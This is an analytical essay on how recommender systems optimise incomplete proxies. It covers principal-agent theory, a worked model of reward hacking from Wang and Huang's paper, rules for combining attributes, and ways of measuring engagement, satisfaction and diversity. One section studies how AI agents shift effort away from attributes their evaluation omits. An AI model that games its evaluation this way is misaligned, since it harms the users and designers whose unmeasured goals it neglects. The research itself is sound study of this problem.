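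Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned the problem into mathematics. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and puts some effort into both tasks, their formula for the best bonus rate, α, simplifies to:

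α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ measure how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the first and second tasks. C₁₂ measures how much work on the first task adds to the worker's burden of doing more of the second. C₂₂ measures how quickly the second task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it.

Suppose both tasks are worth 1 to the employer. If they don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1, as though the unmeasured task didn't exist. If they compete and the ratio is 0.5, the bonus should fall to 0.5. If the ratio is above 1, the employer should penalise measured performance. But if work on the first task makes the second easier and the ratio is −0.5, the bonus should rise to 1.5. So leaving a task out of the bonus scheme is a reason to weaken the incentive only if the tasks compete.

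In the extreme case, the best bonus for the measured attribute is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor has one pool of attention for everything, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's attention to it, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this helps explain why home remodelling contracts so rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and such clauses would be easy to write.

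A fixed price works because we assume the contractor enjoys a certain amount of work and will divide it as the homeowner asks. Software has no such goodwill, so a recommender without an objective would have no basis for choosing any posts, including those that benefit the community.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating jobs, so that one worker handles the tasks that are easy to measure and another handles the rest. The first worker can then have a strong bonus without neglecting anything. X's separate recommender for ads looks like this arrangement, but ads and posts still compete for the same screen, while the two workers don't share their hours.

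### An agent that partly shares the designer's values

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts this economic model to AI. The paper is about AI agents in general, but its mathematics also applies to a recommender. Unlike the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent in this paper can give some weight to attributes that its evaluation leaves out.

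The main result rests on four axioms: the quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions, the evaluation doesn't cover all of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. A fifth axiom, about how the number of dimensions grows when an agent can combine tools, isn't needed for this result. Each attribute's quality, qᵢ, depends only on the effort, eᵢ, that the agent spends on it, with diminishing returns. Total effort can't exceed a budget.

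The agent then behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. These effective weights mix the evaluation's weights, r, with the designer's true weights, w:

effective weight of a proxy attribute = λr + (1 − λ)w

effective weight of an omitted attribute = (1 − λ)w

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. Near 1, the evaluation alone determines what the agent does, and near 0, the agent acts on the designer's true values.

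Their Proposition 1 shows that omitted attributes never get more effort than in the designer's ideal allocation. If every attribute gets some effort in both allocations, the omitted ones get strictly less and true utility is lower than it could be. The proof uses the ratio of each attribute's effective weight to its true weight, which is lowest for the omitted attributes. If one of them still got more effort than in the ideal allocation, the attributes with higher ratios would have to get more too, and the total would exceed the budget.

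The recommender example fits this model if quality is the square root of effort. A quality of 5 then takes 25 units of effort, and a budget of 100 gives the familiar constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The following figures, which are in neither paper, assume that r and w are always 1 and that the proxy contains revenue and engagement quality. The last row goes just beyond the range Wang and Huang allow, to match the agent in the original example.

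| λ | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 18.97 |
| 0.9 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.48 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |

An agent that puts half its weight on true utility and half on the proxy spends 40 units of effort on each proxy attribute and 10 on each omitted one, instead of 25 on each. It still reaches a true utility of 18.97, about 5% short of the best feasible state. Even at λ = 0.85, with 15% of the weight on true utility, the agent would do no net harm to the feed that started at a utility of 16.

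A little concern for the omitted attributes matters even more under the repaired constraint. At λ = 0.5, the agent stops with revenue and engagement quality at 0.61 and diversity and well-being at −0.87, for a true utility of −0.52. True utility ends at about −14 at λ = 0.9 and falls without limit at λ = 1. An agent that cares at all about the omitted attributes eventually stops trading them away because the exchange keeps getting worse, so the loss in this example is unlimited only if the agent is completely indifferent to them.

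Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index. At λ = 0.5 in the table, the index is 1 for the proxy attributes and 0.5 for the omitted ones. They propose calculating it before an AI system is deployed, since developers can often work out how strongly the reward model responds to each dimension. A reward model is the program that scores the system's behaviour in training. The designer's true weights would have to come from experts or user studies.

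They also interpret an index above 1 as a sign that an attribute will get too much effort, and an index below 1 as a sign that it will get too little, but this rule can fail. If the evaluation gave revenue and engagement quality weights of 0.9, their index would be 0.95. Each would still get about 39 units of effort, more than the ideal 25, because the omitted attributes would have an index of only 0.5. When the designer values all attributes equally, as here, comparing their indices with one another is safer than comparing them with 1.

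### Assumptions a critic could reject

Wang and Huang chose axioms that they thought no alignment researcher would deny. One is that an evaluation never covers every dimension. This is hard to deny partly because the analyst decides how many dimensions there are, and can split "engagement quality" into ten finer attributes and find one that the evaluation misses. Wang and Huang reply that their result holds however quality is divided, as long as something is missing. But the result then guarantees only some distortion, which may be small. If the proxy in the example omitted just one of the four attributes, an agent with λ = 0.5 would reach 19.41 out of 20.

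They go further and argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the system that produces it. The four-attribute example contradicts this, because A + B + C + D is a single number and an agent that maximises it reaches the ideal state. The outcome depends on which attributes affect the number and by how much.

The claim that true utility must always suffer is also slightly too strong. If the ideal allocation already puts no effort into an omitted attribute, the agent has none to take away, and its allocation may be ideal too. This can't happen with square-root production, because the first bit of effort on a neglected attribute is always extremely productive.

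The assumption that each unit of effort improves only one attribute deserves more doubt. Economic models with several tasks often let work on one task make work on another easier or harder, as Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) point out in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*. If removing spam improves both engagement quality and well-being, a proxy that includes only engagement quality will still give the agent a reason to remove spam. Wang and Huang accept that such links would reduce the distortion but maintain that too little effort would still go to omitted attributes that are imperfectly linked to the measured ones. Even so, an omitted attribute could end up higher than the designer's ideal if it was largely a by-product of something the evaluation rewarded heavily. Experiments are needed to find out whether a platform's attributes compete with or support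 each other.

The meaning of λ is also unclear for a recommender. Wang and Huang claim only that an agent behaves as if it maximised the weighted sum, and they suggest estimating λ by comparing its behaviour with and without evaluation. Ranking software sorts posts by the same score whether or not anyone is evaluating it. If that score ignores well-being, λ is effectively 1. A value below 1 makes more sense for the company as a whole, since its employees may notice that the comment threads have turned nasty and change the feed, even though no metric covers this.

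## Is a sum the right way to combine the attributes?

All the true-utility figures so far come from adding the four attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a sum only for Proposition 1, not for their theorems. But using a sum strongly affects how much harm the recommender example shows, and a designer could reasonably combine the attributes in other ways.

### What a sum assumes

Ad revenue comes in dollars, while diversity might be a count of topics per feed, so adding them makes sense only after converting both into a common unit of value. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a British guide focused on public-sector decisions, describes a standard method. Each attribute gets a scale, typically from 0 to 100, and a curve that turns measured performance into points on that scale. In the guide's example of a crisis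 response centre, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The analyst then multiplies each attribute's points by a weight and adds the results.

A plain sum such as A + B + C + D also keeps the exchange rates between attributes constant. One point of revenue makes up for one lost point of well-being, whether the community is thriving or nearly gone. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, uses wealth and air to illustrate the problem. How much money would compensate someone for losing some of their air depends on how much air they have left. Applying a curve to well-being that is steep at the bottom can help, because a point then counts for more when well-being is low.

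Applying a curve to each attribute before adding them up doesn't work when the value of one attribute depends on the level of another. For example, a designer may value diversity because varied posts introduce people to new subjects, but extra variety achieves little if engagement quality is so low that people barely take in what they scroll past.

### When a sum can represent someone's preferences

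Multi-attribute utility theory, the subject of a 1976 textbook by Keeney and Raiffa, gives an exact condition for using a sum. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) explains that, with three or more attributes, a sum with a curve for each attribute can represent a person's preferences if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that the person's trade-offs within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others.

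The designer who values diversity only when people are paying attention violates this condition. Suppose two feeds both have well-being of 4 and engagement quality of 5. One has revenue of 6 and diversity of 2, and the other has revenue of 4 and diversity of 6. The designer chooses the more diverse feed. But if engagement quality is 0.5 in both feeds, the designer chooses the more profitable one, because hardly anyone would benefit from the variety.

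No sum can reproduce this switch, whatever curve it applies to each attribute. Engagement quality is the same in both feeds, so it adds the same amount to both totals and can't change which total is larger.

According to the Government Analysis Function, the warning sign is that someone won't state a preference about one attribute because "it depends" on another. The guide recommends trying to redefine the attributes before giving up on the sum. For instance, the designer could replace diversity with the variety of posts that people engage with meaningfully. That attribute would already be low when engagement quality is low, but it would be harder to measure.

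Another option is to add a term for the interaction:

U = A + B + D + (B × C) ÷ 5

With engagement quality at 5, this formula scores the diverse feed 19 and the profitable feed 17. At 0.5, it scores them 9.1 and 10.7, which matches the designer's switch to the profitable feed. Abbas describes a general version with products of pairs, triples and larger groups of attributes. For four attributes it has up to 15 terms, each with its own constant, so the designer has many more judgements to make.

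A designer who multiplies the attributes still satisfies the condition, because the logarithm of A × B × C × D is log A + log B + log C + log D, and taking logarithms doesn't change which state ranks higher. Smith and Dyer use preferences of this kind to show how analysts can arrive at the wrong sum. A person asked what quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1 would naturally answer 0.6, but in the sum of logarithms the halfway point is about 0.45. An analyst who builds each curve from the natural answers adds the attributes themselves instead of their logarithms, and may rank the options incorrectly.

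So far the designer has known exactly what each choice would produce. When the results are uncertain, as they usually are with a redesign, a sum needs a stricter condition called additive independence. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides based on Keeney and Raiffa's book, gives a test for it that uses pairs of gambles. Applied to a feed, with revenue and well-being held fixed, the test could compare these two redesigns:

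- Redesign 1 has an even chance of leaving engagement quality and diversity both at 6 or both at 2.
- Redesign 2 has an even chance of leaving engagement quality at 6 and diversity at 2, or the reverse.

Each attribute has the same chance of ending at 6 in both redesigns, so a designer whose utility is a sum must be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks diversity is worth much more when engagement quality is high would choose Redesign 1, because it offers a chance of having both, while someone who thinks either attribute is enough to make the platform worthwhile would choose Redesign 2, which guarantees one of them. The product of the two attributes averages 20 under Redesign 1 (from 36 and 4) and 12 under Redesign 2, but the sum of their logarithms has the same average under both. Multiplying attributes and adding their logarithms therefore rank known states the same way but can rank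 gambles differently.

### The product and the minimum

Suppose a company has to choose between a profitable feed at (8, 4, 4, 2) and an even feed at (4, 4, 4, 4). The numbers again stand for ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. Both feeds are feasible, since the squares of their numbers add up to 100 and 64.

| Rule | Profitable feed (8, 4, 4, 2) | Even feed (4, 4, 4, 4) | Preferred |
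|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 16 | Profitable |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 | Even |
| Product | 256 | 256 | Neither |

The profitable feed has four more points of revenue than the even feed and two fewer of well-being, so it scores higher under the sum. Under the product, doubling revenue exactly offsets halving well-being. Abbas describes this as a constant exchange rate between percentage changes. The minimum depends only on the worst attribute, so raising revenue from 8 to 9 would not improve the profitable feed's score.

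The rules also respond differently to the choice of scale. If the company measured well-being from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the totals would be 36 for the profitable feed and 52 for the even one, reversing the sum's ranking unless the company adjusted the weights. The minimums would now tie at 4, and the products would still tie, at 2,560. But the product depends on where each scale starts. Adding one point to every attribute on the original scales doesn't change the sum's ranking, but the products become 675 and 625, which puts the profitable feed ahead.

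With the original scales, (5, 5, 5, 5) is the best feasible state under all three rules, but how bad overoptimisation is depends on the rule. The table below uses the earlier example of the feed that started at (1, 1, 7, 7), where the recommender optimises only revenue and engagement quality.

| State | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 49 | 1 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 625 | 5 |
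| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 16 | 49 | 1 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, the final state is 12% worse than the start. Under the other two rules, it scores zero, the lowest possible value. A proxy with three attributes, which ended in a small gain under the sum, would also score zero under those rules because the fourth attribute would still fall to its floor. The sum is therefore a lenient choice for this example. For a designer who regards all four attributes as essential, leaving one out does far more harm than the sum indicates.

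Abbas gives health and consumption as examples of attributes that might each be essential in this sense, so that a person with the minimum of either is as badly off as possible. A platform with no diversity is less obviously worthless. A designer could treat some attributes as essential and others as replaceable, for example by using (A + B + C) × D, which makes only well-being (D) essential.

Strictly speaking, the minimum violates the model's assumption that utility rises with every attribute, and so does the product when an attribute is zero. But Theorem 1 holds whichever rule the designer prefers.

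### Thresholds and lexical priority

A designer can also keep the sum but rule out any state in which an attribute falls below a set minimum. The Government Analysis Function suggests such minimums as a partial remedy for a sum letting good performance on one attribute compensate for bad performance on another. If well-being must be at least 3, this rules out the profitable feed, and the company chooses the even one.

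The drawback of a threshold is the sudden jump it creates. If the minimum for well-being is 3, a feed at 2.99 is unacceptable however good it is otherwise, while at 3.01 the company can trade well-being for revenue as freely as it could without the threshold. Thresholds are also one way to protect attributes that the proxy leaves out, although somebody still has to measure those attributes.

Lexical priority is a more extreme rule, in which the designer compares states on the most important attribute and uses the others only to break ties. If well-being comes first, the even feed beats the profitable one by 4 to 2. But a feed at (0, 0, 0, 4.01) also beats one at (5, 5, 5, 4), and the best feasible state is (0, 0, 0, 10). In this example, lexical priority for well-being leads to the same result as a proxy that omits the other three attributes. Lexical priority also falls outside Zhuang and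 Hadfield-Menell's model, because no continuous utility function can represent it. A milder version gives well-being priority only until it reaches 3 and uses the sum after that.

### Balanced options that a weighted sum can miss

Some comparisons don't require a rule for combining attributes. A feasible state is on the Pareto front if no attribute can rise without another falling. In the recommender example, with floors at zero, the front consists of all the states that use the whole budget of 100. The profitable feed is on it. The even feed uses only 64 units, so the company could improve all four attributes at once. The minimum still ranks the even feed above the profitable one, because the even feed's worst attribute is better even though it leaves part of the budget unused.

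*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) uses the Pareto front to judge recommenders on two goals, relevance to users and fairness towards items. A company that hasn't agreed on a rule for combining its attributes could at least use distance from the front to see whether it can improve one attribute without making another worse. But the front doesn't help the company choose between (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 0, 0, 0), which are both on it.

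Any state that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is on the Pareto front. If it weren't, some other feasible state would be at least as good on every attribute and better on one, so its total would be higher. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) applies this argument to a recommender trained to minimise a weighted sum of two penalties, one for poor recommendations and one for unfairness. The paper extends the guarantee to local minima, settings that no small adjustment can improve, but for those the argument only rules out better settings nearby.

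Some states on the front may not maximise any weighted sum. Suppose a company has three possible designs, and their scores for ad revenue and well-being are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are on the front. If revenue has weight w and well-being has weight 1 − w, the designs' weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two sums is always at least 5, so the balanced design never has the highest sum, whatever the weights.

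*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper, explains the geometry. On a graph of the two attributes, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards until it touches the last available point. That point can't be in a dent in the front. The design at (4, 4) is in a dent because it lies below (5, 5), the midpoint between the extremes. A balanced design at (6, 6) would lie beyond the midpoint, and the sum would select it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

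A convex front, meaning one without dents, doesn't have this problem. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that each point on such a front has a set of weights that can select it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is convex because its budget is a sum of squares. For instance, weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1 select the profitable feed at (8, 4, 4, 2). Real choices between a few finished designs are not guaranteed to form a convex front.

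The company may be able to fill the dent by mixing designs. If it gave half its users the design that scores (10, 0) and the other half the one that scores (0, 10), the averages would be 5 and 5, which beats the balanced design on both attributes. This works if each attribute is an average over separate users. It is less promising for community well-being, since people with different feeds still meet in the same comment threads.

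Both the product and the minimum select (4, 4) here, but a product can miss balanced options too. Among (10, 1), (1, 10) and (3, 3), the minimum selects (3, 3), but the product doesn't, because the products are 10, 10 and 9. Giving the attributes different exponents doesn't make the product select (3, 3) either.

A more general worst-attribute rule, named after the mathematician Chebyshev, compares each option with an ideal point that combines the best available level of each attribute. It chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. In the example with (4, 4), the ideal is (10, 10), so the balanced design has a largest shortfall of 6 and the other two have 10. According to *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026), varying the weights in this rule can recover the whole front even when it has dents. However,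 with equal weights the rule treats (4, 4) and (4, 7) as equally good, so it can miss an improvement in one attribute that wouldn't reduce the other.

Engineers often use weighted sums anyway because they are simple. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, tested the alternatives on fronts with large dents and found that a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule was the most robust. The researchers had to estimate the ideal point during training because the best possible results aren't known in advance. The same difficulty would arise with a recommender.

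### Attributes that arise from feedback loops

All these rules assume that a designer can secure an attribute by including it in the objective. Kristina Lerman disputes this in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, published in April 2026. Lerman argues that diversity and stable preferences depend on the feedback loop between the feed and people's behaviour, so adding such attributes as terms to an objective that maximises engagement won't protect them. She wants limits on the loop.

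An added term can fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. A feed adds a bonus of 0.05 to the predicted engagement of posts on unfamiliar subjects. A familiar post has a predicted engagement of 0.20 and an unfamiliar one 0.17, so the unfamiliar post ranks first with a score of 0.22. Users mostly skip it. After retraining, the model predicts only 0.12 for similar posts, so even with the bonus they score 0.17 and rank below the familiar post.

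Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment of 2006 as evidence of how strong such loops can be. The experiment ranked songs by unknown artists according to earlier downloads. A few songs became dominant, but which ones varied widely between identical settings. A song's quality, measured in a control condition, predicted its popularity poorly. The experiment demonstrates the loop well, but its ranking had no term for diversity, so it doesn't test whether adding one would help.

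The best reply is that the attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describe the state of the whole platform. If the loop makes the platform less diverse, C falls and so does A + B + C + D, so an agent that maximised this total would have to avoid or counteract the loop. The bonus in the example instead rewards a property of one post at the moment of ranking. Lerman's objection therefore applies mainly to scores for individual items.

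Platforms usually score each item separately, even when they use more elaborate methods than a weighted sum. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that the Chinese video company Kuaishou uses for live-stream shopping. It takes predictions such as the chance that a user will buy, like or follow, and combines them differently for each user. Purchases rose by 2.6%. The network still produces one score per item, and its training goal adds up how well the scores rank items for each type of action, without measuring the diversity of the platform.

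This reply is limited, though, because the model leaves out the dynamics that worry Lerman and treats diversity as something the agent simply sets. A real system would have to predict how its recommendations will affect diversity months later, or measure diversity and adjust. Lerman also recommends evaluating platforms on several objectives, including diversity, well-being and the stability of preferences. This is compatible with state-level attributes, and a company could use such measurements when deciding which version of a feed to launch.

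Stable preferences are a harder case than diversity, because an agent could score well on stability by showing people the same few subjects until they stop looking for anything else. The unpredictability in MusicLab doesn't fit the model at all, because it is a difference between several runs of the same system, and no attribute of a single platform's state can represent that.

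## How can each of the four attributes be measured?

The calculations so far have treated all four attributes as known numbers, but on a real platform only ad revenue appears in the accounts. Engagement quality, diversity and community well-being are what social scientists call constructs, like intelligence or political ideology. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they choose something observable to represent it and debate how well it does. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) applies this approach to recommenders, treating clicks and likes as visible traces of a recommendation's hidden value to the user. The method relies on an anchor variable, a signal that ties the hidden value to the recorded behaviour. A user's request to see less of something could serve as one, since it is hard to mistake for approval.

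### Ad revenue

A platform knows its total ad revenue exactly, because advertisers pay it. For ads sold by the view:

revenue = ad impressions × price per thousand impressions ÷ 1,000

Some advertisers pay per impression, which is one display of an ad. A feed that shows 40 million ads a day at $5 per thousand impressions earns $200,000 a day. Other advertisers pay per click, and revenue is then the number of clicks times the price per click.

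None of this measures how much money one more woodworking video would bring in from one user, so the ranking system uses clicks and watch time as proxies. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) gives the usual reasoning that video recommenders aim for prolonged viewing because it increases ad revenue.

Ad revenue depends not only on watch time but also on how many ads the platform shows per hour and what each one sells for. Suppose two people each watch for an hour. One sees 12 ads at $10 per thousand, which earns the platform 12 cents, while the other sees 6 ads at $2 per thousand, which earns 1.2 cents. At those rates, a change to the feed that adds an hour of the second person's time and loses half an hour of the first person's would raise total watch time by half an hour but reduce revenue by 4.8 cents.

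The mismatch grows as decisions get closer to the individual post. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop with people from seven major platforms and distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a goal. The top level is company-wide goals, which include revenue. The second is team goals, which companies judge over 6 to 12 months, and the third is launch decisions, which typically rest on one or two weeks of changes in clicks or impressions. The lowest is the ranking formula, where even revenue, the best-measured attribute, appears only through substitutes. These substitutes can mislead about long-run effects. When Facebook removed most of its quality terms for some users, their activity rose at first but was lower after two years.

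### What people do and what they endorse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe engagement quality as meaningful interactions. A log records that someone watched for nine minutes, but not whether they were glad they did. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people express when asked.

Behaviour is useful evidence because every user supplies it and people can't easily distort it to look good, as they can when they tell a researcher how much they enjoy documentaries. Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop paper's authors, says in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. But he also calls a click ambiguous, because it doesn't show what the person thought of the article afterwards.

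Shirali's model shows how a platform can misread a user who has some self-control. A deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to start a video, and an impulsive part decides how long to continue. Suppose a tempting video holds the user for ten minutes on average and a more rewarding one for four. An algorithm that maximises minutes will keep offering the tempting kind unless the user refuses it often enough. A user who always accepts the rewarding kind must accept fewer than 40% of the tempting videos, because 40% of ten minutes is four minutes. With each refusal, they also miss whatever enjoyment the tempting video offered. In the model, only users who look far enough ahead find it worthwhile to train the algorithm this way, and everyone else gets whichever videos hold them longest.

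To compare engagement with stated preference on a real platform, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to be shown tweets like these. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, scoring them 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers.) But they scored the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for politics, time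 spent and stated preference favored different rankings.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about some twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. Their stated preferences also did not always match what a designer who cares about the community would want. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by those preferences, partisanship and hostility fell, but mainly because users saw fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards their own side.

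Different kinds of engagement also give different evidence of what people endorse. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on human judgements to label which of 19 basic values, such as caring or tradition, a post expresses. They compared these labels with the values that 715 American X users said they held. Posts from followed accounts matched the users' values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that X's ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' values.

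The users' own behaviour may explain this. Among Democrats, the correlation between their stated values and the values in posts was 0.41 for posts they reposted, 0.25 for posts they liked and −0.07 for posts they replied to. For Republicans, the figures were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06. People often reply to argue, so a system that counts each reply as interest will show them more posts to argue with. The researchers had only 961 labelled engagement events, and replies are about 7% of engagement, so the result for replies probably rests on a few dozen cases. They also say that their explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment. The values in a post are also an indirect measure of whether someone wants to see it, since a person can value caring highly without wanting a feed full of posts about it.

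*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that collecting more behavioural data can't close the gap between engagement and welfare, because what people do is a systematically biased guide to what they want and need. This is persuasive for more data of the same kind, since a million extra hours of watch time would have the same bias as the first million. The argument is weaker when applied to the choice of which behaviour to measure, since a repost seems to be better evidence of endorsement than a reply. That choice still depends on what the company is looking for. Cunningham and colleagues report that high-effort actions, such as long comments, tend to be the most valuable for keeping users, but a long comment may be part of a quarrel.

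### Asking users about a post

The Chinese video company Kuaishou asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows the question in about 0.5% of views, because it interrupts people, and that fewer than 2% of those viewers click on it. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers, along with a million records of watch time.

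Kuaishou trains a small, separate set of parameters on the answers, because the behavioural data would outweigh them in a single model. It then uses these parameters to steer the main model towards ranking satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. The question appears only after seven seconds or half of the video, so it provides no data on videos that people swipe away at once. The researchers checked the answers and found that viewers who said they were satisfied also showed more positive behaviour than usual. This suggests that the answers are meaningful, but it can't show that they capture what behaviour misses, which is the reason for asking.

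Facebook asks a random sample of people who watch its short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares the answers with the company's earlier rules for guessing interests. Those rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches they identified. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%. It takes the main system's predictions of likes, shares and so on as inputs, and in effect learns when they are unreliable signs of interest.

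Platforms need models that predict survey answers because they can't ask every user about every post. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation (0.2 squared). Predictions this weak are of little use for judging one person's response to one post, but they can still shift the average over billions of choices. Several platforms also found that how well the same model worked varied by subject, for example between cats and politics.

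Survey results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Cunningham and colleagues note that asking users whether a post makes them angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They add that few people choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which is why YouTube once offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try out wordings until one gives the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

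*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compares three survey questions. Viewers in 18 countries rated whether a video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. Each question drew about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. The survey appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and the researchers weighted the answers to make up for groups that respond less often. The weighting corrects for recorded differences such as age and region, but probably not for a tendency to answer only when a video has made a strong impression.

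Users' average answers to the question about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with the match to their interests. But only the question about returning significantly improved predictions of who came back the next day, raising the accuracy of a model that already had the behavioural data from 78% to 83%. This gives a company that wants to retain users a good reason to ask about returning. But choosing survey questions by how well they predict retention is a risky way to measure engagement quality, because the company would drop "worth your time", the closest of the three to a considered judgement.

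All these questions also leave out what else the person could have been doing. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose comparing a recommended outing with the best one the user would have found alone, after subtracting travel costs. They tested the idea on simulated travellers, whose alternatives they could observe. Someone can be satisfied with every video in a feed and still wish they had gone to bed an hour earlier, so the same comparison would be informative for feeds.

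Researchers have recently tried to get richer answers. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young American adults design news feeds for imagined people with particular values. *Compass* (2026), which collects users' reflections while they are in the feed, points out that language models let people describe what they want in ordinary sentences. The effort this takes may be an obstacle, and participants in the workshop doubted that users who rarely touch a simple button would write full sentences.

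### Negative feedback and classifiers

Users also give feedback when they hide a post, mute an account or choose "not interested". At most a few percent of a typical platform's users use these controls. A visible X on each post gets more use, and the workshop paper reports that this kind of feedback can predict survey answers and quality scores as well as social engagement does. In Shirali's model, an extra click that brings no immediate benefit lets users signal disinterest that their viewing time conceals, and it greatly reduces how far ahead they have to plan. The main weakness is misuse, such as reporting posts to silence opponents, so platforms may cap how much one person's reports count or give users trust scores.

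A classifier can score a post without any response from the viewer. Paid raters label some posts as, say, informative, toxic or spam, and a model trained on their labels scores the rest, including posts nobody has seen yet. Language models make this much cheaper. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the same tweets as their human readers, for example on how angry the author sounded, and the overall pattern of results was the same. GPT-4 saw only the text, without pictures or links, and the readers may have misjudged authors whose politics they disliked.

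A classifier gives a post the same score for everyone, so it can miss harassment that depends on who sent the message and what happened earlier between the sender and recipient. "Nice to see you at the station today" would look harmless to any rater, but not to a recipient who has been avoiding the sender for months.

### Diversity

Diversity is a property of a list, so a single post can't have it. A standard measure is the average distance between items, which requires a number for how different each pair is:

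average distance = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Another is entropy, which depends only on how evenly the items spread over categories such as topics or sources:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the feed in the first category, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. Entropy is zero when everything is in one category and rises as the feed becomes more varied.

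For example, a feed might have ten posts, two each on football, rugby, tennis, cricket and hockey. Assume the distance between two posts is 0 if they are on the same subject, 0.2 if they are on different sports, and 1 if one is on sport and the other on physics. The feed has 45 pairs of posts, of which 40 combine different sports, so the average distance is 40 × 0.2 ÷ 45, or about 0.18. The table compares this feed with a possible replacement.

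| Ten-post feed | Entropy over topics | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two posts on each of five sports | 2.32 | 0.18 |
| Five on football, five on physics | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The sports feed has much higher entropy than the other feed because it has five topics instead of two, but a much lower average distance because those five topics are so alike. An agent told to increase diversity would therefore choose the sports feed if diversity were measured by entropy, and the other feed if it were measured by average distance. Each result also depends on how the platform has already defined its topics. If it filed all five sports under one heading, the sports feed's entropy would drop to zero.

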